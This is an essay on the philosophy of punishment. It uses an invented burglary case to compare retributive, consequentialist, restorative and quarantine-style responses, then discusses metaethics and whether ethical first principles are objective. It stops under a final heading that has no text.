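# Moral Disagreement over Justice and Punishment, and Whether Ethical Axioms Are Objective

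## A crime, three responses and the terms of the dispute

Philosophers of punishment ask what could justify a state in deliberately making life harder for people who break its laws. Retributivists answer that wrongdoers deserve it. Consequentialists, who judge practices by their results, answer that it prevents something worse, usually more crime. Abolitionists think both answers fail and seek an alternative to punishment. Each position has supporters who think ethics needs no supernatural source, so leaving God out of the discussion does not settle the dispute. The disagreement also raises the question of whether a starting principle such as "wrongdoers deserve to suffer" can be true in the way that a claim about the boiling point of water is true, and what follows if it cannot.

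An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. A 22-year-old man with no criminal record breaks into a house and injures the owner. Her injuries heal, but she stays frightened, and she is willing to meet him. Nobody disputes that he did it.

One possible response is three years in prison. Another is a mediated meeting between the two of them that leads to an apology, compensation and a period of supervised work. A third is to release him under supervision and confine him only if the court judges him likely to offend again.

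The case is made up, but the responses have counterparts in practice or in the literature. A draft guideline from the Sentencing Council for England and Wales gave three years' custody as the starting point for the gravest domestic burglaries, whatever the offender's record. The guideline that followed set a range for domestic burglary from a community order to six years in custody, according to the New Law Journal. The restorative justice movement characteristically uses mediated meetings. Supervised release, with confinement if necessary, resembles a proposal by the philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) covers among the alternatives to punishment. They doubt that anyone has the kind of free will that would make punishment deserved, and they compare confining dangerous offenders to quarantine, since a state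 may isolate the carrier of a disease who has done nothing to deserve it.

### What counts as punishment

Only the prison sentence is plainly punishment. Punishment is a burden intentionally imposed, with condemnation, on a supposed offender by someone who claims the authority to impose it. According to the encyclopedia entry on legal punishment, which gives a very similar definition, the search for an exact one will probably fail. A rough definition is still useful because each part excludes something that people might otherwise confuse with punishment.

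The word "intentionally" excludes taxes. Most people find taxes burdensome, but a state would gladly pay for its roads without burdening anyone if it could. A prison sentence that burdened nobody would neither deter crime nor give offenders what they deserve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* uses this contrast and also discusses parking fines, which the requirement of condemnation excludes. A city can fine a driver to discourage bad parking or recover its costs without condemning the driver. In 1965, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments from "nonpunitive penalties", among which he also included demotions and failing grades. A fine for assault might cost the offender as much as a stack of parking tickets, but it is a punishment because the court, in convicting and sentencing him, declares that he did wrong.

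Authority separates punishment from revenge. If the owner's brother tracked the burglar down and beat him, most people would not call it punishment. In *The Justification of Punishment*, Flew (1954) reserved the word for burdens imposed under the authority of the institution whose rule the offender broke. But he allowed that the word is vague and that a case can fail one of the tests and still count as punishment.

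The remaining word, "supposed", allows for the punishment of innocent people. Some philosophers have argued that this is impossible, since punishment by definition falls on the guilty. H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who wrote *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), called this move the "definitional stop" and rejected it. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, gives two reasons. Courts sometimes convict the wrong person, and it makes sense to say that they have punished someone for a crime he did not commit. More importantly, the definition doesn't answer the moral question. Even if punishment did by definition fall only on the guilty, someone could still ask why a society should keep that practice when it could detain and treat dangerous people regardless of guilt. The social scientist Barbara Wootton raised a challenge of this kind, and Hart thought it needed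 a moral reply.

The same caution applies to the burglar. Confining him for the safety of others would not be punishment under the definition, since the state would not intend to burden him or use the confinement to condemn him. But he would be as confined as a prisoner, and the state would owe him a reason too. The mediated meeting is harder to classify. The payments and the work are burdensome, and the owner will presumably tell him what she thinks of what he did, but he agrees to all of it and the aim is to repair harm. Whether that is an alternative to punishment or a form of it is disputed.

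### Hart's three questions

Hart also separated three questions that arguments about punishment tend to run together: why have an institution of punishment at all, whom it may punish, and how much it should punish them. The last question also covers the form of the punishment, such as prison, a fine or unpaid work, though philosophers have said less about that. Someone who says of the burglar "he did it, so he should get three years" has answered the question of whom to punish and assumed an answer to how much, but hasn't explained why there should be prisons.

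Hart called the reason for having the institution its "general justifying aim". The label is a little misleading, since "aim" suggests a future benefit, and a retributivist who thinks punishment is simply fitting also has a reason for having the institution. Hart's own reason was that it reduces future wrongdoing. On Gardner's account, he counted the suffering of the punished as bad, however guilty they were. He still thought courts should generally punish only the guilty, and he did not think the aim of reducing crime could explain why.

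The American political philosopher John Rawls had argued that a practice may exist purely for its good results and still have rules that forbid the people who run it to calculate results case by case. "Punish only the guilty" could be one of those rules. Hart replied that an official might be right to break the rule in an emergency and punish an innocent person, but should then feel the loss of something different in kind from the benefit. According to Hart, Rawls could describe only the exchange of a smaller good for a larger one. Gardner thinks this reply misses Rawls's point, because a rule in force is itself a reason for acting, so an official who breaks it has something to regret even if all the reasons involved derive from a single value.

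Rawls and Hart accepted the same rule but justified it differently. Rawls thought it followed from something more basic, while Hart thought it rested on a value of its own.

### Four first principles

An ethical axiom, or first principle, is a moral claim from which others are derived and which is not itself derived from another within the same system. The last clause matters, because one person's axiom can be another person's conclusion, as the rule about the innocent shows. Four candidates account for most of the disagreement over the burglar:

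- The desert principle: wrongdoers deserve hardship in proportion to their wrong, whatever else comes of it.
- The welfare principle: the right response to a crime is the one with the best total effect on people's lives.
- The repair principle: wrongdoers owe repair to those they wronged, and the people affected should help decide what it is.
- The liberty principle: a person's liberty may be taken only as far as protecting the liberty of others requires.

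In the burglar's case, the desert principle points most naturally to prison, the repair principle to the meeting, and the liberty principle to supervised release. The welfare principle could favour any of the three, depending on how each would affect the people involved.

These are pure forms, and many people mix them. A common mixture, which philosophers call negative retributivism, treats desert only as a limit. Courts may punish only people who deserve it, and no more than they deserve, but desert alone gives courts no reason to punish. This is weaker than the desert principle as worded above. Other people mix the responses without noticing. Flew remarked of punishment that "the same person often holds inconsistent views", sometimes at the same moment, and he thought it hard, even when calm, to be consistent about how much weight retribution should have.

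Flew also argued that to justify something is always to justify it rather than some alternative, against a particular charge, and by reference to some person or principle. People usually leave all of this unsaid, which is why these arguments so often stall. An advocate of prison who says that the burglar deserves three years has justified the sentence by reference to the desert principle. But to a listener who gives desert no weight, the advocate has not yet offered any justification, and repeating the point will not help.

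### What kind of claim a first principle is

The question of which of the four principles to accept belongs to normative ethics, the study of what is right and what people ought to do. Metaethics is the study of what people are doing when they make moral claims and whether anything makes those claims true. Two people may both accept the desert principle even though one considers it a fact and the other a commitment. People who agree about the nature of moral claims may also disagree about what should happen to the burglar.

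The main metaethical positions differ in what they imply about a sentence such as "the burglar deserves three years". Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or practises, so the sentence could be true even if every judge and citizen denied it. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude and is not an attempt to state a truth. A. J. Ayer, the British philosopher, thought that saying "stealing money is wrong" is rather like saying "stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgments are attempts to state truths, but that none of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares error theorists to atheists, who take "God loves you" for a real assertion about the world but think the world lacks what would make it true. An error theorist would likewise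 say that there is no property of deserving three years for the burglar to have. Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group, so the sentence may be true by one society's standards and false by another's.

These positions also differ over how to explain a quarrel about the sentence. For a realist, one person believes what the other denies, and they cannot both be right. For many non-cognitivists, the two have conflicting attitudes; they want different things done with the burglar and cannot both have their way. Relativists have more trouble explaining the disagreement. On the crudest version of their view, each speaker merely reports his or her own approval or disapproval, so both reports can be true and the two do not disagree. Critics since G. E. Moore in 1912 have objected to this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's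 *Moral Disagreement* (2021) sets out several ways in which subtler relativists have tried to account for the disagreement.

"Naturalism" has two uses in ethics. Naturalistic ethics is any account of ethics that appeals only to the natural world, whether or not it holds that there are moral facts. Moral naturalism is the narrower view that there are moral facts and that they are natural facts. A utilitarian who identifies moral obligation with the production of happiness is a moral naturalist, since nothing about happiness is scientifically mysterious. An error theorist who believes only in what science can accommodate rejects moral naturalism but still gives a naturalistic account of ethics. Realists, non-cognitivists, error theorists and relativists can therefore all agree that ethics needs no supernatural source.

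### Three kinds of relativism

"Relativism" is also ambiguous. Descriptive relativism is the claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim about truth given above. Normative relativism, as Wong (1998) defines it in *Moral relativism*, is the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality. People often infer each of these claims from the one before, but descriptive relativism does not entail metaethical relativism, which in turn does not entail normative relativism.

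A 1996 survey reported by Statistics Canada asked people in eleven western industrialised countries to choose a sentence for a burglar convicted for the second time. Respondents in Canada, the United States, England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland chose prison by a wide margin, while those in Austria, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland much preferred community service. Courts differ too. Heard's *Exploring global disparities in criminal sentencing* describes vast disparities between jurisdictions in how they use custody for burglary, drug importation and murder. But such findings do not establish even descriptive relativism, because two publics with identical principles could choose different sentences if they believed different things about what prison does to people.

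Even if the disagreement were fundamental, metaethical relativism would not follow, since people can disagree about a question that has an answer, as scientists often do. John Mackie, the best-known error theorist, used moral diversity as a premise in his case against moral facts, but he granted that it does not directly imply that there are none. An argument for that conclusion needs further premises, for instance about why people disagree or whether reasoning could ever settle the matter.

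Normative relativism does not follow from metaethical relativism either, because "People ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that if moral claims are true only relative to a society's standards, this one may be true in some societies and false in others. A Swedish relativist who judges by Swedish standards can condemn a long American sentence for burglary without contradicting herself. A realist can think that the Americans are mistaken about what burglars deserve, and also that outsiders should leave them to run their own courts.

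## What it means to say that ethical axioms are not objective

Someone who says that the desert principle is "not objective" may mean that nobody can prove it, that it holds only because people think it does, or that a person who rejects it need not be making a mistake. People often treat these as the same claim, but one can be true of a principle while the others are false.

### From axioms to verdicts

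In a two-page 1950 essay included in *The Theory of Relativity*, Einstein compared ethical first principles to the axioms of mathematics. He thought that people who agree on a few such principles can derive other moral rules from them. His example was the rule against lying. Lying destroys people's trust in what others say. Without that trust they can hardly cooperate, and without cooperation human life is barely possible or tolerable. So anyone who thinks that human life should continue, and that there should be as little pain and sorrow as possible, has a reason not to lie. The claims about trust and cooperation are factual. Only the two principles about human life and suffering are ethical, and the example gives no argument for them.

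The same method works for the burglar. Suppose he knew what he was doing, and the court believes that prison would make him more likely to offend after his release and would deter few other people. The court also believes that the meeting would ease the owner's fear and that the burglar would probably not offend again under supervision.

| First principle | Facts that matter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
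| Desert | He knowingly broke in and injured her | Three years in prison |
| Welfare | Prison would do more harm than good; the meeting would ease her fear and cost little | The meeting, compensation and supervised work |
| Repair | He harmed her, and both are willing to meet | The meeting, on terms that the two of them help to decide |
| Liberty | He is a low risk under supervision | Supervised release, with confinement only if the risk rises |

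Some of these verdicts depend on the forecasts. If the court learned that three-year sentences deter many burglars, the welfare verdict could change to prison. If the burglar threatened to go back to the house, the liberty verdict could change to confinement. The desert verdict would stay the same in both cases, because on that principle only what he did counts.

But the desert verdict also needs a premise that the table leaves out, a scale that matches wrongs to amounts of hardship. The principle calls only for hardship in proportion to the wrong, which isn't enough to arrive at three years. That figure comes from the draft English guideline. Someone could accept the principle, use a milder scale and give him six months. Einstein said the method works only if people state their premises precisely enough, and people arguing about sentencing often don't.

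Once the facts and the missing premises have been stated, a person who still rejects a verdict has to reject the principle behind it. The remaining question is what reasons anyone can give for a principle.

### Why axioms resist proof

One way to prove a moral principle would be to derive it from facts. In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. On the usual reading, he meant that a valid argument cannot have an "ought" in its conclusion unless it has one in its premises. Someone can believe that prison would halve the burglary rate and deny, without contradiction, that the court ought to use it. The argument works if we add that courts ought to do whatever most reduces burglary, but that is a moral principle that needs its own defence. Likewise,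 the fact that a burglar chose to break in implies nothing about what he deserves without a principle that connects choice with desert. Einstein accepted Hume's point. Woo notes in *Einstein's Morality* that he read Hume avidly in his youth, and in the 1950 essay Einstein states plainly that scientific statements of fact cannot produce ethical directives.

Hume's gap limits what people can derive, though, and a claim that nobody can derive may still be true. Hume similarly argued that no record of past sunrises entails that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet few people conclude that there is no fact about whether it will.

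Another way to prove an ethical axiom would be to define its moral word in factual terms, so that the axiom became true by definition. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that every such definition fails. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people who understand both words can ask it seriously. Suppose someone defines "he deserves hardship" as "most people who know what he did want him to suffer". A neighbour who knows that most people want an offender to suffer can still wonder whether the offender deserves it, so the definition does not capture what "deserves" means. Many moral naturalists reply that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Even if they are right, the axiom would not be true by definition, because what a moral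 term refers to would have to be discovered, as chemists discovered that water is H2O.

The German philosopher Hans Albert thought that this problem extends beyond ethics. *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita* (Havlík, 2025) sets out his argument that anyone who demands a justification for everything must also demand one for each justification. The justifications then either go on forever (which is impossible in practice), return to a claim that itself needed justification, or stop at a dogma. For example, an advocate of prison may say that wrongdoers deserve hardship because justice requires it, and that justice requires it because justice means giving people what they deserve, which is circular. Or she may say that they simply deserve it, which is a dogma. Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who boasted of pulling himself and his horse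 out of a swamp by his own hair.

Havlík doubts that this is a genuine trilemma, because a circle is a regress that loops back on itself, which leaves only a choice between going on and stopping. He also denies that reasons form a single chain. Most claims need more than one premise, so the reasons branch and increase in number at every level. Neither correction helps the advocate of prison. Iwasa's *Moral Applicability of Agrippa's Trilemma*, which uses an older name for the problem, examines various replies and concludes that the trilemma holds at least for attempts to justify morality by reason. But it holds for physics and arithmetic too, so it cannot show that ethics is less objective than they are. Albert took the trilemma as a reason to stop looking for certainty and to expose every claim, including norms and values, to criticism.

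### Self-evidence

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have stopped the regress and denied that the stopping point was arbitrary. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that a person who reflects carefully on them can see that they are true without inferring them from anything else. One of his examples was that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one person matters no more than the good of any other. Sidgwick knew that people mistake habit and strong feeling for insight, so he required that the principle's terms be clear, that it still seem evident after careful reflection, that it be consistent with whatever else seems self-evident, and that other competent people not deny it. A person who learns that an equally careful thinker rejects her axiom should lose confidence in it, unless she has more reason to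 suspect an error in the other person's thinking than in her own.

The desert principle does badly on these conditions. "In proportion" is unclear because the principle supplies no scale. When people imagine a burglar whose punishment would help nobody, even by deterring others, some still think he should suffer, while others find the suffering pointless. The principle also conflicts with the welfare principle, so anyone who finds both evident must be wrong about at least one. Competent people, including Pereboom and Caruso, deny it, and Sidgwick himself reported a strong moral aversion to the view that wrongdoers should suffer even when no one benefits. The weaker claim that courts should not punish the innocent does much better, but on Rawls's account it is a conclusion, not an axiom.

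A principle that fails Sidgwick's test may still be true, and mathematics would not easily pass the test either. Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, discusses the axiom of infinity in *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*. The axiom states that there is an infinite set, and modern mathematics relies on it, yet someone can fully understand it and still doubt it. His *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), a summary of his book on the subject, concludes that mathematical beliefs have no better claim than moral ones to be self-evident or provable. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to derive mathematics from logic, thought the reason to accept an axiom was largely that it implied many propositions that hardly anyone doubts and none that is probably false.

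### Einstein's appeal to experience

Einstein held a comparable view of ethics. He wrote that for pure logic all axioms are arbitrary, including ethical ones. Logic can show what follows from a set of axioms and whether they contradict one another, but it gives no reason to prefer one consistent set to another. However, he thought ethical axioms were far from arbitrary psychologically, because they come from people's inborn tendency to avoid pain and death and their accumulated emotional reactions to how their neighbours behave. In his view, morally gifted individuals put forward principles so comprehensive that others recognise their own experience in them. He thought people find and test these principles much as they do the axioms of science, and he ended the essay with "Truth is what stands the test of experience."

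Einstein's account of where axioms come from helps explain why some are widespread, but it does not identify the right ones. Anger at a neighbour who breaks in and hurts someone is clearly an emotional reaction to behaviour, so the desert principle has as good an origin as the two demands behind the rule against lying. Yet he rejected retribution. Woo describes Einstein's letters to his friend Otto Juliusburger about Hitler's responsibility for the crimes of the Second World War. Einstein thought that Hitler could not have acted otherwise, and that the law should protect human welfare by stopping future Hitlers instead of concentrating on retribution. His objection therefore rested on his denial of free will, and a retributivist with the same inborn tendencies but a different view of free will could disagree with him.

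It is also unclear how experience could test an ethical axiom. A physicist derives a prediction and checks it against observation. An ethical axiom, combined with facts, yields a verdict such as "he ought to go to prison", and no observation could show whether that verdict is true. A society could live by the desert principle for a century and record how often offenders reoffended and how victims felt. But people would need a moral standard to decide whether those results counted against the principle, and a retributivist could reasonably say that the purpose of punishment was never to reduce reoffending. Experience could show whether people still accept an axiom after living with its results, but two societies could live contentedly with opposite axioms, and both axioms would pass that test.

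Some readers have taken Einstein to mean more than this. Harris (2011) concluded in *My Friend Einstein?* that Einstein put moral truth on the same footing as mathematical and scientific truth. In *Einstein, Ethics, and Action*, Fawkes (1999) contrasted the essay's closing lines with a 1979 magazine advertisement that credited Einstein with showing that "we live in a world of relative values". Fawkes is right about the physics, since the laws of relativity hold in every frame of reference. According to Siegetsleitner (2017) in *Philipp Frank on relativity in science and morality*, the physicist Philipp Frank, whose 1950 book included the essay, also thought that relativity in morality leaves room for objectivity.

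But Einstein made the derivation of moral rules depend on people agreeing about the premises. He had also said in a 1941 broadcast that the scientific method can provide the means to people's goals but not the goals themselves. The closing lines therefore fit better with the modest claim that axioms must make sense of human experience than with the claim that they are true whatever anyone feels.

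### Adjusting principles to cases

People's reactions to particular cases are a more promising kind of evidence. Rawls called one method that uses them reflective equilibrium. A person starts with moral judgements she is confident about and looks for principles that would organise them. When a principle and a judgement clash, she gives up whichever she finds less credible, and continues until her principles and judgements fit together.

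Suppose she accepts the desert principle but is sure that it would be wrong to imprison the burglar if prison would help nobody and the owner had begged the court not to. She might weaken the principle, so that desert only sets a limit on punishment. Then she remembers an elderly war criminal who is no danger to anyone, and she cannot accept letting him go free, so she has to adjust something again.

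A principle can be an axiom of ethics even if a judgement about one burglar can overturn it. A claim is an axiom because of its place in a system, and a person can give a principle that place and still revise it when its consequences are unacceptable, as Whitehead and Russell did with the axioms of logic. Someone may object that a principle open to revision in this way is hardly a foundation, and this is fair as a description of how people come to accept principles. Particularists, who think the search for general moral principles is misguided, would do without such principles altogether, but they are left with unproved judgements about single cases, and Albert's question about what justifies those judgements is just as hard to answer.

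Reflective equilibrium shows that an axiom without a proof can still have support, but that support may not be enough to choose between rival axioms. Clarke-Doane thinks it would be hard to find ethical axioms that the starting judgements come close to determining uniquely. A retributivist and an abolitionist who react differently to the burglar could each reach a coherent set of beliefs and still disagree about what to do with him.

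### Two senses of "objective"

In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane separates two ideas that philosophers usually treat as one under the word "objective". The first is mind-independence, which a claim has if it is true or false whatever people think. The second is that a question is single-answer, meaning that at most one of the conflicting answers to it is right.

Geometry shows how someone can be a realist about a subject without thinking its axioms are objective. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, two straight lines must meet if a third crosses them so that the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees. In hyperbolic geometry, they need not meet. Each geometry is consistent if the other is. The question of whether such lines must meet in physical space has one answer. In pure mathematics, though, the postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic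 ones, and there is nothing more to find out. A mathematician may be a realist, believing that both kinds of space exist independently of human minds, and still think it is a mistake to ask which is the true one.

Clarke-Doane then supposes that ethics is similar, and that besides the property of being what one ought to do, there is another, ought*, which resembles it but applies to different acts. He thinks such rival properties are plentiful, since on a standard view there is a property for almost every predicate. "She ought to do it" and "she ought* not to do it" could then both be true, whatever anyone thinks. In geometry, the inquiry could end there, but someone deciding how to act would still have to choose between doing what she ought and doing what she ought*.

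Suppose a judge becomes convinced that there are two properties of this sort connected with desert. A burglar deserves-1 three years in prison, and he deserves-2 only to compensate the owner and work under supervision. The judge can accept both claims, but she still has to make an order, and the burglar cannot spend the next three years both in prison and out of it. A sentence of eighteen months would not give effect to both. If she postpones the decision, she must still choose whether to hold him in the meantime. Clarke-Doane gives a similar example. Even if the ordinary concept of responsibility entailed retribution, another concept, responsibility*, would not, and people would have to decide which to use in dealing with one another.

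Clarke-Doane argues that no moral fact can settle the judge's question by itself. If a conclusion follows from one premise, it still follows when someone adds a second. So if "he deserves-1 prison" settled what to do, it would still settle it after the judge learned that "he does not deserve-2 prison". But learning this reopens the question, so Clarke-Doane infers that the original fact never settled it. He concedes that the logical rule does not strictly apply, because a decision is not a proposition. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), he calls this the New Open Question Argument, since it extends Moore's claim about natural facts to moral facts. He concludes that questions about what to do are objective in the sense that they require one answer, but not in the sense that a fact supplies it.

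### Can the judge ignore the rival?

Clarke-Doane's argument works only if the judge has some reason to consider the rival property, and its existence alone isn't such a reason. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, invents a property, ought+, which matches "ought" except that it never applies to helping someone across the street on a Thursday. If there is such a thing as what one ought to do, this property exists too, but nobody needs to worry about it. The judge could likewise ignore a kind of desert that excludes burglaries committed on Thursdays.

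Eklund thinks a rival concept becomes troubling when it could have the same role in people's deliberation as the original. If another country's judges used "deserved" to refer to deserved-2, and let it guide their sentencing exactly as deserved-1 guides hers, it would seem dogmatic for her to prefer her own concept because it is hers. But perhaps no such country is possible. If a word's role in deliberation determines what it refers to, both sets of judges are talking about the same property, and at least one set is wrong about it.

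Eklund also thinks that the need to act proves much less than Clarke-Doane suggests. An agent can do only one thing, so she must arrive at one answer, which Eklund calls "forced uniqueness", but another agent need not arrive at the same one. Two judges with identical files could send one burglar to prison and the other to a meeting, and each would have answered the question in front of her. Eklund is right about this. Because the judges must act, they cannot dismiss their disagreement as a matter of two meanings of "deserved", but it does not follow that either of them is mistaken. The need to act has more force where people must act together. A legislature can enact only one rule on sentencing for burglary, so its members cannot each follow their own concept of desert. Clarke-Doane mentions coordinated action but does not develop the idea.

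Another dispute is whether "what to do" could have a rival of its own. Clarke-Doane thinks the idea is unintelligible, again because a person can do only one thing. Eklund replies that this argument works if settling what to do just means deciding to do it. But many philosophers already accept that a person can judge that she ought to act without deciding to, so the conclusion would be less new than it looks.

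In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Berry questions whether the judge's predicament is possible as described. Perhaps anyone who understands "ought" and accepts that she ought to do something must intend to do it, unless she is conflicted or weak-willed. If so, a judge who hears about the rival concept goes back to asking what she really ought to do with the burglar, rather than whether to do what she ought.

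Sarah McGrath, another critic, argues that some facts do settle questions of this kind, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane answers that what will happen does not entail what anyone ought to expect, for the reason Hume gave. He also denies that his argument needs rival moral properties. A person who sees a child drowning has to know that the child is in danger and that she can help, but she does not have to establish that helping would be good. Similarly, the judge might consider what the burglar did, what the owner wants and what each sentence would lead to, and then decide without consulting any further fact about desert. A retributivist could accept this description and add that the judge should decide on the basis that the burglar broke in and hurt the owner.

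## Naturalistic accounts of ethics and their different first principles

A naturalist judge cannot justify sending the burglar to prison by saying that God commands it or that his soul needs to suffer, but she can still choose any of the four first principles. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong, in *Naturalizing Ethics*, require people to justify norms without invoking the views or commands of a divinity. Most naturalists endorse the Golden Rule, for instance, although it appears in sacred texts. They only deny that its authority comes from a supernatural source. Similarly, many believers have thought that God punishes the wicked, but an atheist can also accept the desert principle and think that wrongdoers deserve hardship.

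Naturalists therefore need another way to choose a first principle, and they have proposed several. Each includes an account of what makes a moral claim correct, and so of what evidence could settle an argument about the burglar. Most of these philosophers were not writing about punishment, so applying their accounts to his case requires some inference.

### Goodness as something like health

Cornell realists hold that moral properties are natural properties, and that people can investigate them much as scientists investigate other natural properties. The name comes from Cornell University, where Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon worked or studied in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains their view by comparing goodness to health. People cannot see health directly, as they see redness, and healthy people do not all look alike.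 Doctors recognise health by its causes, such as food and the absence of disease, and by its usual effects, such as energy and long life. Cornell realists think that people can recognise goodness in the same way.

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, gave a detailed naturalistic account that begins with human needs. Some are medical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. He thought the goods that satisfy these needs support one another when people have them in moderation, and that mutual respect, democracy and access to education help to hold them together. For Boyd, this self-sustaining cluster defines moral goodness, and a policy is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or strengthens whatever unites them. He compared moral practice to car design, where economy, performance and comfort can conflict but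 a good engineer finds ways to improve them together.

On this account the evidence is partly historical. Boyd regarded political change as a kind of experiment and thought nobody could have understood what democracy does for human well-being before the first limited democracies existed. A Cornell realist would try to settle the burglar's case by asking what each response has done to people in similar cases. Prison might make him lose his friendships and his ability to cooperate with others, and the meeting might give the owner back some control over her life.

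Boyd's view comes closest to the welfare principle, though it includes more than happiness in welfare. He called it consequentialist and considered justice derivative, so a claim about what the burglar deserves would need support from claims about human goods. But he offered the view only as a "worked example" of how to defend moral realism, and he thought others could probably defend realism from different moral starting points.

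A retributivist could also be a naturalist, but would have to hold that desert is itself a natural property with causes and effects. Sturgeon argued that people think Hitler was evil because he was evil, and that his evil also explains what he did. A retributivist might similarly say that people are outraged by a light sentence for a brutal crime because it is less than the criminal deserves. Gilbert Harman objected to explanations of this kind. In his example, retold in *Ethics and Naturalism* (Greif 2023), someone sees hoodlums set fire to a cat and judges that they are doing wrong. Harman thought that the witness's upbringing and attitudes fully explain the judgement, with no need for a fact about wrongness. Outrage at the light sentence seems at least as easy to explain without a fact about desert.

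### What people would want if they knew everything

Peter Railton, whose work philosophers often group with Cornell realism, started from what is good for one person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels terrible but doesn't know he is dehydrated. If he knew all the facts, he would want himself to drink clear liquids, so drinking them is good for him whether or not he now wants to. More generally, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want it for someone in his actual position.

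Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, then defined the right act as the one that it would be rational to approve with full and vivid information, counting the interests of everyone affected equally. This requires comparisons between people. For example, I would have to judge whether losing my fear if I were the owner would matter more to me than avoiding three years in prison if I were the burglar. Railton assumed that fully informed people would give fairly stable answers to such questions.

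He also thought that history could provide something like experimental evidence. A society that persistently discounts a group's interests is liable to unrest, which can push it to give those interests more weight. His examples include the movements for voting rights, religious freedom and collective bargaining. The process is unreliable, because a group may be too scattered, weak or frightened to protest, and plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years. Prisoners also find it hard to organise, so a lack of protest would be poor evidence that their sentences are right.

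Railton's account supports a form of the welfare principle. The burglar's interests count as much as the owner's, even though he has done wrong. But Railton admitted that historical evidence of this general kind is not enough to choose between close rivals, such as a principle that maximises the total benefit and one that also takes account of how benefits are distributed. These principles could lead to different conclusions about a long prison sentence that gave thousands of householders slightly more security but did great harm to one man.

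The evidence would do even less to persuade a retributivist. Railton thought people should question a moral intuition, however firm, if its best explanation gives no significant role to the pressures that lead societies to take more interests into account. If the intuition that the burglar deserves to suffer fails this test, a retributivist can reply that anyone who applies the test already assumes that morality is about interests. Greif objects on different grounds, concluding that an account like Railton's does not reconcile naturalism with objective morality, partly because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Railton conceded that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right, so a thief can understand that his conduct is unjust and still ask why he should care.

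### What a good human being would do

Neo-Aristotelians such as Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse begin with the idea that a good thing is good as a member of its kind. Oaks need deep roots and wolves hunt in packs, so an oak with shallow roots or a wolf that hunts alone is defective. Foot thought that people can be defective in the same sense, since humans also depend on cooperation. Hursthouse lists four ends of human life: to stay alive, to have offspring, to enjoy oneself in typically human ways without suffering, and to belong to a group that works well. Humans are special in that they pursue these ends by reasoning, so a good person reasons well about how to act and has virtues such as courage and generosity.

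A claim about the burglar is then correct if it fits what such a person would do. Evidence about human life matters, including what victims need and how groups recover from crime, but it doesn't determine which of the four principles to adopt. Hursthouse's fourth end gives a reason to respond to burglary in some way. Justice is a virtue, but a just person might give the burglar the hardship he deserves or see that he makes amends, and she would also have to consider mercy. Aristotle thought a judge should restore equality between the parties by taking away the wrongdoer's gain, which sounds closer to repair than to retribution.

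Critics object that some characteristic human behaviour is bad. The encyclopedia entry mentions ideological wars and altruism that extends only to family and friends, and the desire for revenge could easily be added. Neo-Aristotelians usually answer that fighting ideological wars is unreasonable, so a good person would not do it. That answer makes the account much harder to test, because we would need a way to recognise good reasoning without already knowing what is right. An advocate of prison and an advocate of the meeting could each describe a wise judge who agreed with them.

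### Moral emotions

Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and sociologist, traced moral ideas to emotions. In *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–1908), he classed moral disapproval with anger and revenge as retributive emotions, hostile reactions to whoever causes pain, and he linked moral approval to gratitude. He counted disapproval as moral when it is disinterested and impartial. For example, a neighbour's indignation at a burglar is moral if the neighbour would be equally indignant had the victim been a stranger. Westermarck concluded that moral judgements have no objective truth, because emotions are neither true nor false.

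Jesse Prinz, an American philosopher, defended a related view in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). On his account, a person who thinks burglary is wrong is disposed to feel emotions such as anger when others commit it and guilt when she commits it herself. Prinz held that burglary is wrong relative to people who have that disposition.

Psychologists could find out whether someone has such a disposition, and new facts can change what she feels. The neighbour might calm down on learning that a gang had threatened the burglar. But if she is still angry once she knows all the facts, Prinz's account gives no grounds for calling her mistaken, and the same is true of another neighbour who knows the same facts and feels mostly pity.

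These accounts start from emotions that include anger at wrongdoers, which explains why the desert principle attracts people but does not justify it. Some philosophers argue that an evolutionary explanation of retributive feelings discredits the principle. An account's conclusions also depend on which emotion it starts from. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, defend Michael Slote's view that an act is wrong just when it shows that the agent lacks empathy, and they think this makes moral claims objectively true or false. The burglar's attack shows a lack of empathy, but so would a sentence from a judge who gave no thought to what prison would do to the burglar. Empathy for both the owner and the burglar leads more naturally to the meeting than to prison.

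### Morality as a way of living together

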